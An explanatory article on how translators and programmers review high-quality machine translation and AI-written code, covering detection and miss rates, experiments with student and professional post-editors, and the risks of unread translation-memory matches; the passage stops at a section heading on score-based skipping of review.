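# Professional review of high-quality machine translation and AI-generated code

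## What reviewers of machine translation and AI-written code do

Professional reviewers check and correct machine output before anyone relies on it. Translators and programmers now do a great deal of this work. Translators compare machine translations with the original texts and fix errors, while programmers read AI-written code and decide whether it may go into a product. Both tasks grew out of the older practice of reviewing colleagues' work. The material is different now because current systems make few mistakes, and those that remain tend to be in sentences that read well and programs that run.

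### Post-editing and revision

A post-editor works with a source text, such as an English marketing page, and a machine's draft translation of it into German. Translation software splits both into segments, usually single sentences, and displays them side by side. The post-editor corrects each draft segment against its source. Some segments have no fresh machine translation because the software first searches its translation memory, a database of earlier translations, for the same or a similar sentence.

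Researchers at Duke University and the translation company Welocalize published working instructions for post-editors in *LangMark* (2025), a collection of 206,983 machine-translated segments in seven languages, each with its English source and a professional's correction. The post-editors compare the source with the draft, quickly decide which parts of the draft are usable, and keep as much of it as they can. Then they check terms against the client's glossary and style guide. Keeping the draft saves time, because a post-editor who retranslates every sentence takes about as long as a translator.

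How much post-editors change depends on the language. The translation engine behind *LangMark* had been trained on the client's kind of text, and its drafts needed roughly one edit for every seven words in Italian and Brazilian Portuguese, one for every three in German and nearly one for every two in Russian. Post-editors therefore leave a large part of most drafts unchanged, and they have to judge correctly that this part needs no edits.

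The client and the translation company agree beforehand how much to correct. Light post-editing makes a draft understandable but leaves clumsy style alone, which may be enough for an internal memo. Full post-editing aims for a text as good as a human translation: accurate, grammatical, consistent in its terms, and as readable as if it had been written in the target language.

Revision is a separate step, done by a second person. The reviser compares the finished translation with the source again, regardless of who or what produced the translation. A reviser may read several pages without finding anything to change, whereas a post-editor expects to make changes in most paragraphs.

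Two international standards describe these steps. ISO 17100:2015 requires a translation company to have a second qualified person compare every translation with its source. A read-through of the translation alone is optional. The standard does not cover machine translation followed by post-editing. ISO 18587:2017 does, with requirements for full post-editing and for the competence of post-editors. Both standards specify who checks a translation and what they check it against, but neither sets a share of errors that the check must catch, so a certificate is evidence about a company's procedure and only indirectly about its translations.

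Certification is also becoming less common in Europe. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) found that the share of language companies with an ISO 17100 certificate was slowly falling, the share with ISO 18587 had stalled, and about 30% of companies held no certificate. The share of corporate and public-sector translation departments that require ISO 17100 from their suppliers fell from 23% to 18% in a year. Part of the decline among language companies is due to the sample, which included more small companies than before, and small companies are less likely to be certified.

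### How much translation now works this way

In the same survey, language companies reported using machine translation in 50% of their projects, and independent professionals in 54% of their work. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* gives earlier figures of 40% for 2024 and a little over 30% for 2023. These figures are the respondents' own estimates. ELIS Research had 1,322 respondents, including 179 companies and 654 independent professionals, and warns that they come mainly from the smaller end of the European market.

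Using machine translation includes more than post-editing its output. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, cite a 2025 British survey in which post-editing made up 23.5% of translators' work on average. Almost two thirds of respondents said it was less than a quarter of their work, and close to one in five said it was more than half. The gap between 54% and 23.5% probably has to do with who decides to use machine translation. In the European survey, 69% of independents used it on their own initiative, often perhaps as a source of ideas, while clients had machine-translated only 24% of projects before handing them over. That 24% is close to the British 23.5%, though the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

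Translators seem to be doing more post-editing and revision, but how much they do is less clear. Bowker and Rodrigues polled Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025, and more translators agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating towards post-editing or revision. RWS's *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025* reports that 90–98% of machine translation and language model users do at least some post-editing. However, RWS sells translation technology and services, and "some" may mean a quick look at a few sentences. Universities are adjusting too. In *Competence Framework 2026*, Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the list of skills that European master's programmes in translation aim to teach, and gave machine translation and language models as the reason.

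### Reviewing code

Programmers organise review around the pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code. A developer makes the changes in a separate copy and asks the project to accept them. Colleagues see the removed and added lines marked. They comment on particular lines ("what happens if this list is empty?"), and the developer answers or changes the code. Once satisfied, a reviewer approves the request, and someone merges the changes into the shared code. Each project decides how many people must approve a request and who they may be.

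Before or during this exchange, a server usually runs the project's tests. A test is a small program that calls a piece of the code with a chosen input and checks whether the result is what the test's writer expected. A test for a function that adds tax to a price might call it with 100 euros and a rate of 20%, and fail unless the answer is 120. Large projects have thousands of tests, and a failed one normally blocks the merge.

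AI changes the roles in code review. A developer describes a task, and an AI system writes the code, often writes the tests as well, and sometimes opens the pull request. The developer is then the code's first reader, much like a post-editor with a draft translation. A colleague who approves the pull request resembles the reviser. In a small team, one person may do both jobs, in which case nobody else has checked the code even though the pull request is marked as approved.

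A post-editor corrects the draft by hand, while a code reviewer more often describes the problem and sends the code back to a colleague or the AI system. The reviewer then has to read the new version to see whether the fix worked.

### Errors on the surface and errors of meaning

Some errors are visible in the product itself. In translation these are fluency errors, such as a wrong word ending, a misplaced comma or a word that does not exist, and a reader can spot them without the source text. One Japanese draft in *LangMark*, translated from English, had a stray percent sign where the name of a filter belonged. Similar errors in code include missing brackets and misspelt names. The compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can execute, rejects many of these before a human reads the code.

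With an accuracy error, by contrast, the sentence is good French but its meaning differs from the original. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) gives an example from a British newspaper editorial that OpenAI's GPT-5 translated into French. The original speaks of a war that "has horrified European populations". One French draft used an idiomatic phrase meaning that the war had deeply shocked public opinion, but omitted that the public was European. Someone who read only the French would have had no reason to suspect the omission. Three of the six translation students who post-edited this draft left it uncorrected.

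The corresponding error in code is wrong logic. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but the code grants it only on orders above 50 euros. The program compiles, runs, and handles orders of 40 and 60 euros correctly, but it wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50. The faulty line differs from the right one by a single character and would be correct if the shop offered free delivery only above 50 euros.

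The two kinds are less sharply divided in practice than in their definitions. A German draft in *LangMark* rendered the "pitch" of a business presentation with the word for tar. An alert reader might suspect an error without the source, because tar is out of place in a marketing brochure, but only the source can confirm it. An error in a Spanish draft was harder to catch. The draft turned "our people", meaning a company's staff, into the people of a nation or community. Even comparing the two segments may not reveal this error, because the English words allow both readings. The post-editor has to know that the document comes from a company talking about its employees, which is easier to forget when translation software presents the text one sentence at a time.

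### What each reviewer can check against

The source text states almost completely what a translation should convey. A reviewer can compare each sentence in the draft with the original to check that the meaning is the same. This is usually enough to tell, although "Our people" shows the limits of the method. But a translation can't be tested by running it, as code can. If a clause in a French contract has lost its "not", no program will fail and reveal the error, so a person has to compare the sentences, including those that seem fine.

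Unlike a translation, code can be tested by running it, but it seldom comes with a full statement of what it should do. A request to "add free delivery for large orders", for example, leaves open whether 50 euros counts as large, whether the threshold applies before or after a discount, and what happens when the customer returns half the goods. The AI system has to settle each of these points to write the code. A test checks only the points that somebody thought to write down, and if the same system wrote the test, the test may contain the same guesses. The reviewer therefore has to work out the intention from the request, the rest of the program and knowledge of the business before judging whether the code meets it.

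### Detection rate and residual errors

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds and corrects. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Residual errors are those still in the work after review, and they follow from the other two quantities:

residual errors = errors present × (1 − detection rate)

Reviewers may well miss a larger share of errors as machine output improves, but the finished work can still contain fewer errors. If a system makes 100 errors in a long document and the reviewer corrects 60 of them, then 40 remain. If a better system makes only 20 errors in the same document and the reviewer, reading page after page of clean text, corrects 6 of them, then 14 remain, even though the detection rate has halved from 60% to 30%. More errors remain only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. Because the miss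 rate cannot exceed 100%, a system that makes fewer than 40 errors in this document leaves fewer than 40 even if nobody reviews it.

In an experiment by Scourneau and De Faria Pires, students post-edited two GPT-5 drafts of the same 594-word editorial, with six students working on each draft. Two professional translators had first marked every error they could find, 31 in a fairly literal draft and 24 in a more idiomatic one. On average, the students left 49.2% of the marked errors untouched in the literal draft (about 15 per text) and 70.8% in the idiomatic draft (about 17 per text). More marked errors therefore remained untouched in the idiomatic draft, even though it had fewer to begin with.

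But students often changed a faulty passage and left it partly or wholly wrong. They fully corrected only 30.6% of the errors in the literal draft and 15.2% in the idiomatic one. If those figures are used as the detection rates, as the definition requires, about 21.5 errors remain in the literal draft and about 20 in the idiomatic one, which reverses the ranking. Gaps of one or two errors between groups of six students are too small to show which draft was the better starting point, and the stricter count is a little harsh because it gives no credit for partial repairs.

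The formula leaves out errors that the reviewer adds, for example by "correcting" a sentence that was right, so an assessment of the finished text has to count those separately. It also gives every error the same weight, so a count of 24 against 31 does not reflect that the two professionals sometimes judged the errors in the idiomatic draft to be more serious.

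## Do reviewers miss more errors as the output improves?

Two small experiments suggest that students miss a larger share of the errors when they correct a better machine draft. Their finished translations still usually have fewer serious errors than those made from a worse draft, or about as many. Experiments with professionals measured the finished translation rather than the share of errors missed, and draft quality affected it less than one might expect.

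### The same text, three years apart

Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated a 2014 experiment after Google Translate had switched from a statistical engine to a neural one. The statistical engine assembled sentences from phrases found in existing human translations, while the neural network generates sentences itself, usually in much more natural language. Both times, students post-edited a Japanese draft of the same 486 words about Steve Jobs from the English Wikipedia. There were 43 students the first time and 28 the second, with about the same level of English.

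The statistical draft used in 2014 contained 31 major errors, and the neural draft used in the repeat contained 10. On average, students corrected 77.7% of the major errors in the statistical draft and 68% in the neural one, leaving 6.9 and 3.2 major errors per text respectively. The miss rate rose by almost half, but the number of major errors left fell by more than half.

The better engine would have led to a worse text only if the detection rate had fallen below 31%. At that rate, a student corrects 3.1 of the 10 major errors and leaves 6.9, as many as the average student left in 2014. Even the weakest student in the second group corrected 40%, leaving six.

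These figures leave out minor errors, which rose from 12 in the statistical draft to 17 in the neural one. Yamada did not count how many minor errors the students corrected. If they had corrected none in either year, the finished texts would have contained slightly more errors in total with the neural engine than with the statistical one (20.2 against 18.9). The improvement is therefore established only for major errors, though those matter most to a client.

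The fall in the detection rate is less certain. One error out of ten is ten percentage points, about the size of the whole drop. Yamada describes the correction rate as poorer with the neural draft in the abstract, but reports no significant difference in the conclusion. The two groups also came from different years and partly from different universities. They were English majors who had taken two or three class sessions on post-editing. They had a week to do the work at home, so nobody knows how long they spent on it or what they looked up.

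### Two drafts from the same model

Scourneau and De Faria Pires avoided the problem of different cohorts by randomly assigning their twelve students one of two GPT-5 translations of the same editorial. The students were in the second year of a master's degree and had long training in translation but little in post-editing. They had 110 minutes in class for the task. The researchers produced one translation with a basic request and the other by asking for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, natural French and no constructions copied from English.

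Students varied widely around the average miss rates of 49% and 71%. Based on the average of the two annotators' counts, individual students left between 29% and 77% of the marked errors untouched in the literal draft and between 58% and 85% in the idiomatic one. The groups overlap, but the gap between their averages is larger than the one Yamada found, and students were randomly assigned to the drafts.

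The break-even calculation works for any pair of drafts:

break-even miss rate = miss rate with the old draft × (errors in the old draft ÷ errors in the new draft)

If reviewers of the new draft miss more than this, more errors remain than before. The literal draft replaces the old one in the second and third rows below.

| Comparison | Errors in the drafts | Miss rate, old draft | Break-even miss rate | Actual miss rate, new draft |
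|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada, major errors | 31 → 10 | 22% | 69% | 32% |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, errors left untouched | 31 → 24 | 49% | 64% | 71% |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, errors not fully corrected | 31 → 24 | 69% | 90% | 85% |

Google's neural engine made a third as many major errors as its predecessor, so reviewers could miss a much larger share of them and still leave fewer in the final text. The idiomatic GPT-5 draft had only about a quarter fewer errors than the literal one, and a moderate rise in the miss rate can cancel that improvement.

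Students also introduced new errors. Averaged over the two annotators, they added 5.5 per text to the literal draft and 3.3 to the idiomatic one. They made more edits to the literal draft, about 36 per text against 21, and each edit could introduce an error. The finished texts had about 27 faults each for the literal draft and 22 for the idiomatic one, including partial repairs and new errors. The students who edited the idiomatic draft missed more errors but produced better texts by this count, though six students per draft is too few to support a firm conclusion.

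It's also debatable whether the idiomatic draft counts as improved output. The same model wrote both drafts, and the annotators sometimes judged the idiomatic draft's errors to be more serious. The experiment is better evidence about style than about what happens when a company buys a stronger system.

*Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) examines how students post-edit fluent output in another language pair. It can't show whether reviewers miss more errors as the output improves, because the students worked with only one kind of draft. Twenty Spanish undergraduates each had ChatGPT-4.5 translate a 127-word German news report on inflation and then post-edited the result for up to 45 minutes. The researchers recorded 67 machine errors in the work of twelve students. These students corrected 37 of the errors, left 23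 unchanged and replaced 7 with different errors. They also turned 28 correct passages into incorrect ones. The twelve finished texts therefore contained 58 errors, only nine fewer than ChatGPT had made.

The other eight students' texts had no recorded instances, not even a corrected machine error, which is odd given that everyone used the same prompt. Mihalache and Varela Salinas didn't interview these students and can't say whether they were confident, uninterested or trusting. The 55% detection rate among the twelve may therefore be too high for the whole class.

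### Professionals and the finished text

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, hired nine professional English-to-Spanish translators to post-edit drafts from nine statistical systems. The systems differed only in their training data, which the researchers halved repeatedly, from 14.7 million sentence pairs down to 57,000. Each translator worked on output from all nine systems and never saw the same sentence twice. The researchers scored the post-edited sentences and failed any that scored below 95%.

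32 of 135 sentences failed with the weakest system, and 15 of 132 failed with the strongest. But the sixth-best system led to the fewest failures, 10 of 134, and only the gap between that system and the weakest was statistically significant. Very poor drafts seem to have led to somewhat worse translations, but there was no clear pattern among the better systems. Nearly all the remaining major errors were errors of meaning, mostly mistranslations.

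The systems in that experiment are now far behind the state of the art. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, used 13 neural systems for English into Czech, most of them fairly good and similar in quality. They ranked the systems by BLEU, an automatic score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Fifteen professionals post-edited 99 segments from news articles, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Seventeen other professionals then revised the results, marking each error they found and rating its severity from 0 to 3.

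The average severity per sentence was not significantly related to the system's BLEU score. Post-editing still reduced the average severity for one of the strongest systems, from 0.83 in the raw output to 0.28 in the post-edited version.

If better drafts contain fewer errors and the finished texts contain equally many, post-editors must have missed a larger share of the errors in the better drafts. That reading of the result would support the claim about miss rates, but a real improvement could also have been lost in the noise. Only one post-editor handled each system's version of each document, so differences between people mix with differences between systems. The type of text also mattered a lot, with an average severity of 0.26 for the lease and 0.74 for the news. And the revisers could mark only the errors they noticed. Mistranslations smooth enough to get past both professionals were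 not counted, which would make some systems look better or worse than they were, in ways nobody can reconstruct.

A larger experiment, reported in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), did find an improvement. In it, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with none. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations, an effect small enough that it could easily fail to show up among fifteen post-editors. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as the more skilled. The grades don't show what share of errors the translators missed, but they make it hard to argue that better models generally lead to worse finished translations.

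Still, the best machine draft does not always lead to the best post-edited translation. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared three systems that translated abstracts of language technology papers from English into French. They scored each text out of 100, subtracting points for each error according to its severity. DeepL produced the best drafts, followed by Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation. After post-editing, the Systran texts scored 89.68 and the DeepL texts 84.53.

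The kinds of errors each system made may explain this. About a quarter of DeepL's errors changed the content of the source, compared with roughly a tenth of Systran's. Systran made more language and terminology errors, which a post-editor who knows the field can spot in the French. But the comparison is based on 24 hand-annotated abstracts. Minder and colleagues also report corrected and missed errors by group of post-editors, not by translation system, so readers can't check whether post-editors missed more errors in the DeepL drafts.

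The group of sixteen experts in language technology, many of them working on abstracts of their own papers, fully corrected 72% of the machine errors, while the group of four translators, linguists and students corrected 54%. That 18-point gap is nearly twice the drop that Yamada reported between two generations of Google Translate. If a company moves to a better system and also gives the work to someone who doesn't know the subject, it may blame the system for errors that were missed because the reviewer changed.

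### Harder errors

If the rise in the miss rate is real, the simplest explanation is that better systems first stop making the errors that are easy to catch. Reviewers would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors even if they were as careful as before.

An invented example shows how a change in the mix of errors can lower the detection rate by itself. A draft has 20 easy errors, of which reviewers catch and correct 90%, and 10 hard ones, of which they catch and correct 40%. They correct 22 of the 30, or 73%. A better system makes only 4 easy errors and 8 hard ones. The same reviewers, reading in the same way, now correct 6.8 of the 12, or 57%. The number of errors left in the text still falls, from 8 to 5.2.

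In practice, too, editing reduces some kinds of error more than others. Comparin and Mendes (2017), in *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing*, examined English texts that the translation company Unbabel had translated into Italian with Google Translate and sent to its online community of editors. The first edit reduced the number of errors by 85%, from 1,104 to 170. Fluency errors fell by 90.2% and accuracy errors by 76.7%. If a new system made only accuracy errors and the editors performed as before, the overall reduction would drop to about 77%.

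The 85% that Yamada cites as a professional standard for the correction rate comes from one company's editors working on one set of texts, so it is a weak basis for a target. It is also a net figure, since the second count includes errors that the editors introduced. The annotation tool allowed only one error per word or phrase, so a mild error could go unrecorded until an editor fixed a more serious one in the same place. This is probably why Comparin and Mendes recorded no terminology errors in the machine drafts and 14 after editing.

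Yamada's data partly support this explanation. With the neural draft, 38% of the errors students left were in a single segment. The English said that Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer", but the Japanese said he had moved to NeXT. The sentence sounded natural, and most students left it alone. Another 14% were in a segment where Jobs "became a member" instead of being credited as an executive producer of *Toy Story*. Here most students noticed that something was wrong but didn't know what the English meant, and some changed the translation to say that Jobs had invested money.

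These two segments had also been the worst in 2014, with a different engine and different students, which suggests that the English itself was difficult for this kind of reader. But the neural engine correctly translated two other segments that the 2014 students had handled badly, so the errors it removed weren't all easy ones.

Yamada adds that the neural engine's errors, mostly distortions of meaning, resembled those the students made in their own translations. The old engine left words untranslated and got particles wrong, which students could see and repair. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake about the English has no reason to object to the translation. This may matter more as systems improve, because they increasingly handle the source language better than some of the people who check them.

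The German–Spanish study supports the same conclusion. Students corrected 7 of ChatGPT's errors in punctuation and formatting, but they corrected only 3 tense errors and left 9. Spanish has two common past tenses where German news often uses one, and the right choice depends on whether the event is linked to a particular month or quarter.

### Fewer errors expected

A reviewer who has found nothing wrong for ten pages may read the eleventh less closely. They may then miss even an easy error that they would have caught in a worse draft, where other errors would have kept them alert.

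One possible reason Scourneau and De Faria Pires give for their result is that the idiomatic draft needed fewer changes, which made the work more monotonous and may have made the students less vigilant. This is plausible, but their experiment is a poor test of it. The idiomatic draft contained 24 marked errors for 594 words of English, or about one for every 25 words, so errors were not rare. The class also lasted only two hours, which is short compared with a day of post-editing.

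Yamada's students don't seem to have tried less hard with the better, neural draft either. They rated post-editing it at 79% of the effort of translating from scratch, compared with 75% for the statistical draft. The difference was not significant, and self-rated effort is a rough measure.

So of the three explanations, lower expectations have the least support in these experiments, but they also had the least chance to appear. A natural test would be a long document with an error every few pages, which is closer to what professionals now receive and quite unlike any of the student tasks.

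### Fluency taken as a sign of accuracy

The remaining explanation is that fluent wording makes errors harder to notice. People who know a language well treat clumsy wording as a sign of a mistake, so a reviewer may compare only the odd-sounding sentences with the source. Unlike lower expectations, this effect works sentence by sentence, so reviewers would miss fluent mistranslations even in a draft full of errors.

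Ordinary users seem to react to fluency this way. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw translations with different kinds of error and then said how willing they were to use the tool again. The effect of a harmless fluency error on their willingness did not differ significantly from that of a harmful error of meaning. Professionals who have the source text beside the draft are much better placed to judge the translation, so the result is only a reason to suspect that they react similarly.

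*Beyond Human-Only* (2024) reports that post-editors changed less in human translations than in machine translations. The researchers suggest that familiar patterns of wording made the human errors harder to see. If so, machine output should become harder to check as it comes to resemble human writing. But post-editors would also make fewer changes if the human translations needed fewer.

In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) wrote software to estimate how often a fluent translation says something quite different from the source. They ran it on 36 systems that translated talks from six languages into English. One system, for example, turned a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young into a remark about going to bed. Such segments made up less than 2% of every system's output. They were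 more common in neural than in statistical systems of similar quality, and they became rarer as a system improved.

These figures are encouraging about gross errors, but we can learn little from them about subtle ones. Martindale and colleagues set their threshold using randomly paired sentences, so the software would flag a translation about as unrelated to its source as two random sentences are to each other. It would normally miss a dropped "not". They also didn't test human readers, so the figures show how often a reviewer might be misled in this extreme way, but not how often that happens.

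The two GPT-5 drafts are the best evidence for the effect of fluency on people trained to translate. GPT-5 translated the same editorial twice, and students missed more errors in the version with more natural French. That version's richer vocabulary also remained in their finished texts. However, the two drafts contained different errors, and those in the more natural version may just have been harder to find, particularly where the model had restructured a sentence and students could no longer match it phrase by phrase with the English.

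### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test this by keeping the errors the same and changing the text around them. They would use seeded errors, which are inserted deliberately to measure the detection rate. For example, they might change "within 30 days" to "after 30 days" in a contract and put that exact sentence into several drafts of the contract.

Four versions of a text, all containing the same seeded errors, would be enough to separate the possible causes. The rest of each version would be either idiomatic or stiff, with either many other mistranslations or almost none. Researchers would assign reviewers to the versions at random and count only the seeded errors. If reviewers miss these equally often in all four versions, neither expectation nor style matters, and reviewers probably miss more errors from better systems because those errors are harder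 to spot. If they miss more wherever other errors are rare, the cause is that they expect fewer errors, and the effect should grow as they read on. If they miss more in idiomatic text, regardless of how many other errors it contains, they are treating fluency as a sign of accuracy.

Researchers who place the same sentence in different texts can test only how the surrounding text affects reviewers. To test the effect of the sentence's own fluency, they would need to put the same error in two wordings, one natural and one stiff, and make sure the error was equally easy to see when either wording was compared with the source. This is difficult because rewording a sentence often changes how easily a reader can match it with the source.

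The experiment would also have to be much bigger than the ones with students. Researchers need almost 400 seeded errors per version to reliably tell a miss rate of 40% from one of 50%. With ten errors per reviewer, that is about 40 reviewers for each version. In practice it would take more, because a careless reviewer misses several errors, so ten errors checked by one reviewer provide less information than ten checked by different reviewers. Putting more errors into each document would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but errors would no longer be rare in the versions where they are supposed to be.

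A limited search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no study that put the same seeded errors in drafts of different quality. *QE4PE* (2025) used seeded errors, but to compare ways of highlighting suspected mistakes.

### Code review

All these experiments concern translation, so they are evidence only by analogy that programmers miss a larger share of errors as AI-written code improves.

The analogy with translation is strongest for harder errors. Compilers and tests remove many visible mistakes before a person reads the code, and an AI system that runs the tests itself will remove more. The reviewer is left with the errors that pass every test, such as a delivery threshold that is wrong for an order of exactly 50 euros. Clear names, tidy formatting and confident comments could also reassure a programmer, as good French reassures a translator. But a programmer who doubts a line can run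 it with an input of 50, a check that has no counterpart in translation and may limit the damage.

The same experiment would work for code. Researchers could plant the same faulty lines, containing one wrong comparison, in pull requests from a weaker and a stronger AI system and measure how often reviewers find the error in each. They would need to record whether each reviewer ran the code or only read it, since the right test would expose the error however good the rest of the pull request was.

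## Deciding what may go out unchecked

Clients decide that some text needs no reviewer, and every error in that text stays in the finished work. Since the late 1990s they have made this decision about sentences reused from translation memories. They now face the same decision about machine translations that score well in an automatic check and AI-written code that passes its tests.

### How a translation memory finds a match

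The software compares each segment of a new text with the source segments in the translation memory. If it finds an identical one, it offers the stored translation as an exact match, or 100% match. Otherwise it offers the translation of the most similar segment as a fuzzy match.

Guerberof Arenas (2012), in *Productivity and quality in the post-editing of outputs from translation memories*, describes the usual way of measuring similarity. The software counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the old source segment into the new one. Products differ in the details, and many count characters, but a version that counts words is easier to follow:

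match = 1 − (words changed ÷ words in the longer segment)

Suppose the memory contains the nine-word sentence "The files in this folder are not automatically updated". A new sentence that replaces "folder" with "directory" and one that leaves out "not" each differ from it by one word, so both get a match of 89%. The old translation may need no change in the first case, but in the second it says the opposite of the new source. The percentage measures only how much of the wording has changed, so a translator has to read both segments to find out whether the change matters.

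Many tools also recognise in-context exact matches. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) defines these as exact matches where the segments before and after are also the same as in the translation memory.

### Why clients pay little for exact matches

Translators usually charge by the word, with a discount that depends on how closely the text matches previously translated text. Guerberof Arenas gives typical rates of 20–30% of the full price for exact matches and fuzzy matches of 95–99%, 60% for matches of 75–94%, and the full price below that. Some clients pay nothing for exact matches and lock them so the translator can't edit them.

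This is reasonable from the client's point of view. The client has already paid for the translation, someone has accepted it, and customers may have been reading it for years. Rewording it costs money and makes the new manual inconsistent with the old one.

But a higher match doesn't always mean less work, although the discounts are based on the idea that it does. By the word count above, a 20-word sentence that has lost its "not" is a 95% match. The translator gets the same low rate for it as for an exact match.

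For *Translators on translation memory (TM)*, LeBlanc (2013) interviewed more than 50 language professionals at three Canadian translation firms and services and watched translators at work. LeBlanc concluded that the software's design bothered them less than the administrative and business practices that came with it. *Subjective Responses to Translation Memory Policy in the Workplace* (Mossop, 2019) drew on surveys of Ontario translators and described a classic industrial conflict, in which managers and clients wanted more productivity while translators didn't want to lose income or be told how to translate. This research explains how translators came to have so little say over recycled text, but it doesn't measure how many errors got through as a result.

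A translator paid a quarter of the normal rate has less time to look for errors but can still correct them. If the text is locked, even errors the translator notices stay in.

### How stored errors spread

An error in a translation memory reappears whenever its source segment recurs. If the memory contains a mistranslated safety instruction that is used in forty manuals, the client prints the error in all forty. Correcting one manual helps the others only if the correction is also saved to the memory.

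Post-editing is a new source of such errors. Most of Yamada's students did not correct a sentence saying that the head of Apple had moved to NeXT. If a professional had saved that sentence in a client's translation memory, the software would later have offered it as an approved translation, possibly locked against editing.

A stored translation can also be right in one place and wrong in another. In German software, "Open" is "Öffnen" on a button that opens a file but "Geöffnet" in a list of files that are already open. In-context matching prevents many of these mistakes because the neighbouring segments usually differ, but it can't prevent them all. "It is empty" becomes "il est vide" or "elle est vide" in French, depending on the gender of the noun that "it" stands for, and that noun may be three segments back.

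An in-context match shows only that a segment and the text around it are the same as before. The first translation may have been wrong, or the client may have changed its terminology since. Nunziatini and Speroni reason that someone has already verified the quality of such a match, but how carefully anyone checked it depends on the earlier job.

### Do translators catch errors in a memory?

Lynne Bowker tested this in a 2005 pilot study. Three groups of students had 40 minutes to translate the same short text, one without a translation memory, one with a good memory and one with a memory containing seeded errors. According to Ford's summary in *Can you trust a TM?* (2016), both groups with a memory worked faster, but the third group let some of the seeded errors through and produced worse translations. Bowker concluded that translators who use a memory may not be critical enough of its suggestions.

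Ford repeated the third group's task with 69 master's students in London, who worked into 14 languages, and 30 professionals in Saudi Arabia, who worked in pairs from English into Arabic. The text had 14 sentences, and there was no time limit. Ford seeded the errors by altering the English side of the translation memory, for example by deleting the "not" from "are not automatically updated", and leaving the translation unchanged.

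Sixty percent of the students corrected the faulty exact matches, compared with only 40% of the professionals. The professionals did better with fuzzy matches, where 76% made the necessary changes, compared with 53% of the students. The professionals changed 3% of the correct exact matches, while the students changed 28%, usually for the better. This pattern would make sense if the professionals hardly read the exact matches.

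However, the professionals had learned to use the software only the day before. They repeatedly told Ford that the quality didn't matter because this was only training, and some said they had noticed the errors and left them. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of what translators would catch in paid work.

Ribas López (2007) made the consequences of a missed error clearer to the participants. Four professionals, each with more than three years' experience, worked with a translation memory seeded with three types of error, knowing that it would be used for future jobs. They returned it with errors still in it, and only one of them reported any. Four people are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, a client who relies on translators to keep a memory clean should probably ask them explicitly to report errors, and pay them for it.

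### Memory matches compared with machine output

These experiments don't show whether a memory match is safer than a machine translation. In an earlier pilot with the same title as the 2012 work, Guerberof Arenas had eight professional translators translate 791 words of English software text into Spanish. A third of the text was new, a third came with fuzzy matches of 80–90% from a translation memory, and a third came with drafts from a statistical translation engine. The translators couldn't see whether a draft came from the memory or the engine.

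The eight translators' finished texts contained 27 errors in the new part, 34 in the machine-translated part and 65 in the fuzzy matches. Every translator left more errors in the fuzzy matches than in either of the other parts. Yet the two kinds of draft had needed about the same amount of correction, with 22 errors and necessary changes in the fuzzy matches and 27 errors in the machine output. Guerberof Arenas suggests that the machine's errors, mostly in grammar and word order, were obvious in the Spanish. The fuzzy matches read naturally, and most of the changes they needed could be found only by comparing them with the new English.

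The larger study of 2012, with 24 translators and three reviewers, did not find this gap. The reviewers found errors in 18.2% of the segments that started as fuzzy matches, 18.1% of those that started as machine translations and 27.3% of those translated from scratch. These figures are less exact than they look, because the reviewers knew where each segment came from and often disagreed about how many errors a translator had left in the first two groups. Together, the two studies give clients little reason to trust a fuzzy match more than a machine draft just because a person wrote it.

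The same comparison now matters for AI post-editing, in which a language model corrects the draft. Nunziatini and Speroni tested such a system at their employer, Welocalize, on English texts translated into ten languages. In the production setup, 45% of segments started as machine translations and 19% as fuzzy matches of at least 75%. The other 36% were exact or in-context matches, which the system skipped to preserve approved wording. Sixty professional translators marked the errors in a sample of 6,618 segments.

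Fuzzy matches contained 33% of the severe errors and had about twice as many per segment as the rest. The same language model did better when it worked only from Google Translate drafts. That setup accounted for 13.7% of the major and critical errors in the five systems tested, compared with 21.7% for the production setup. Nunziatini and Speroni think the model may preserve or amplify faults in fuzzy matches, but they didn't isolate this effect. They also don't report how many severe errors the exact matches contained, which a client would need to know before leaving them unchecked.

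### A job of 10,000 words

An invented job shows how much a fairly clean but unread part can contribute to the errors in the finished text.

| Part of the job | Words | Errors per 1,000 words | Errors present | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches, unread | 3,000 | 3 | 9 | 0% | 9 |
| Everything else, reviewed | 7,000 | 10 | 70 | 80% | 14 |

The unread exact matches contain 9 of the 23 remaining errors (39%) but only 30% of the words, even though they had a much lower error rate than the rest before the review. They now have 3 errors per 1,000 words, compared with 2 per 1,000 in the other 7,000 words. If the reviewer has an hour left, it is probably better spent reading the exact matches than rereading the rest, where the reviewer has already missed the remaining errors once.

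Better machine translation makes the unread part more important. Suppose a new engine halves the errors in the 7,000 words from 70 to 35, and the reviewer now finds only 70% of them. That leaves 10.5 errors in those words, so the nine in the unread exact matches become 46% of the remaining errors.

A reviewer who read the exact matches would still miss some of the nine errors. One who found 80% would remove about seven, and one who found 40–60%, as in Ford's experiment, would remove four or five.

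### Segments that skip review because of a score

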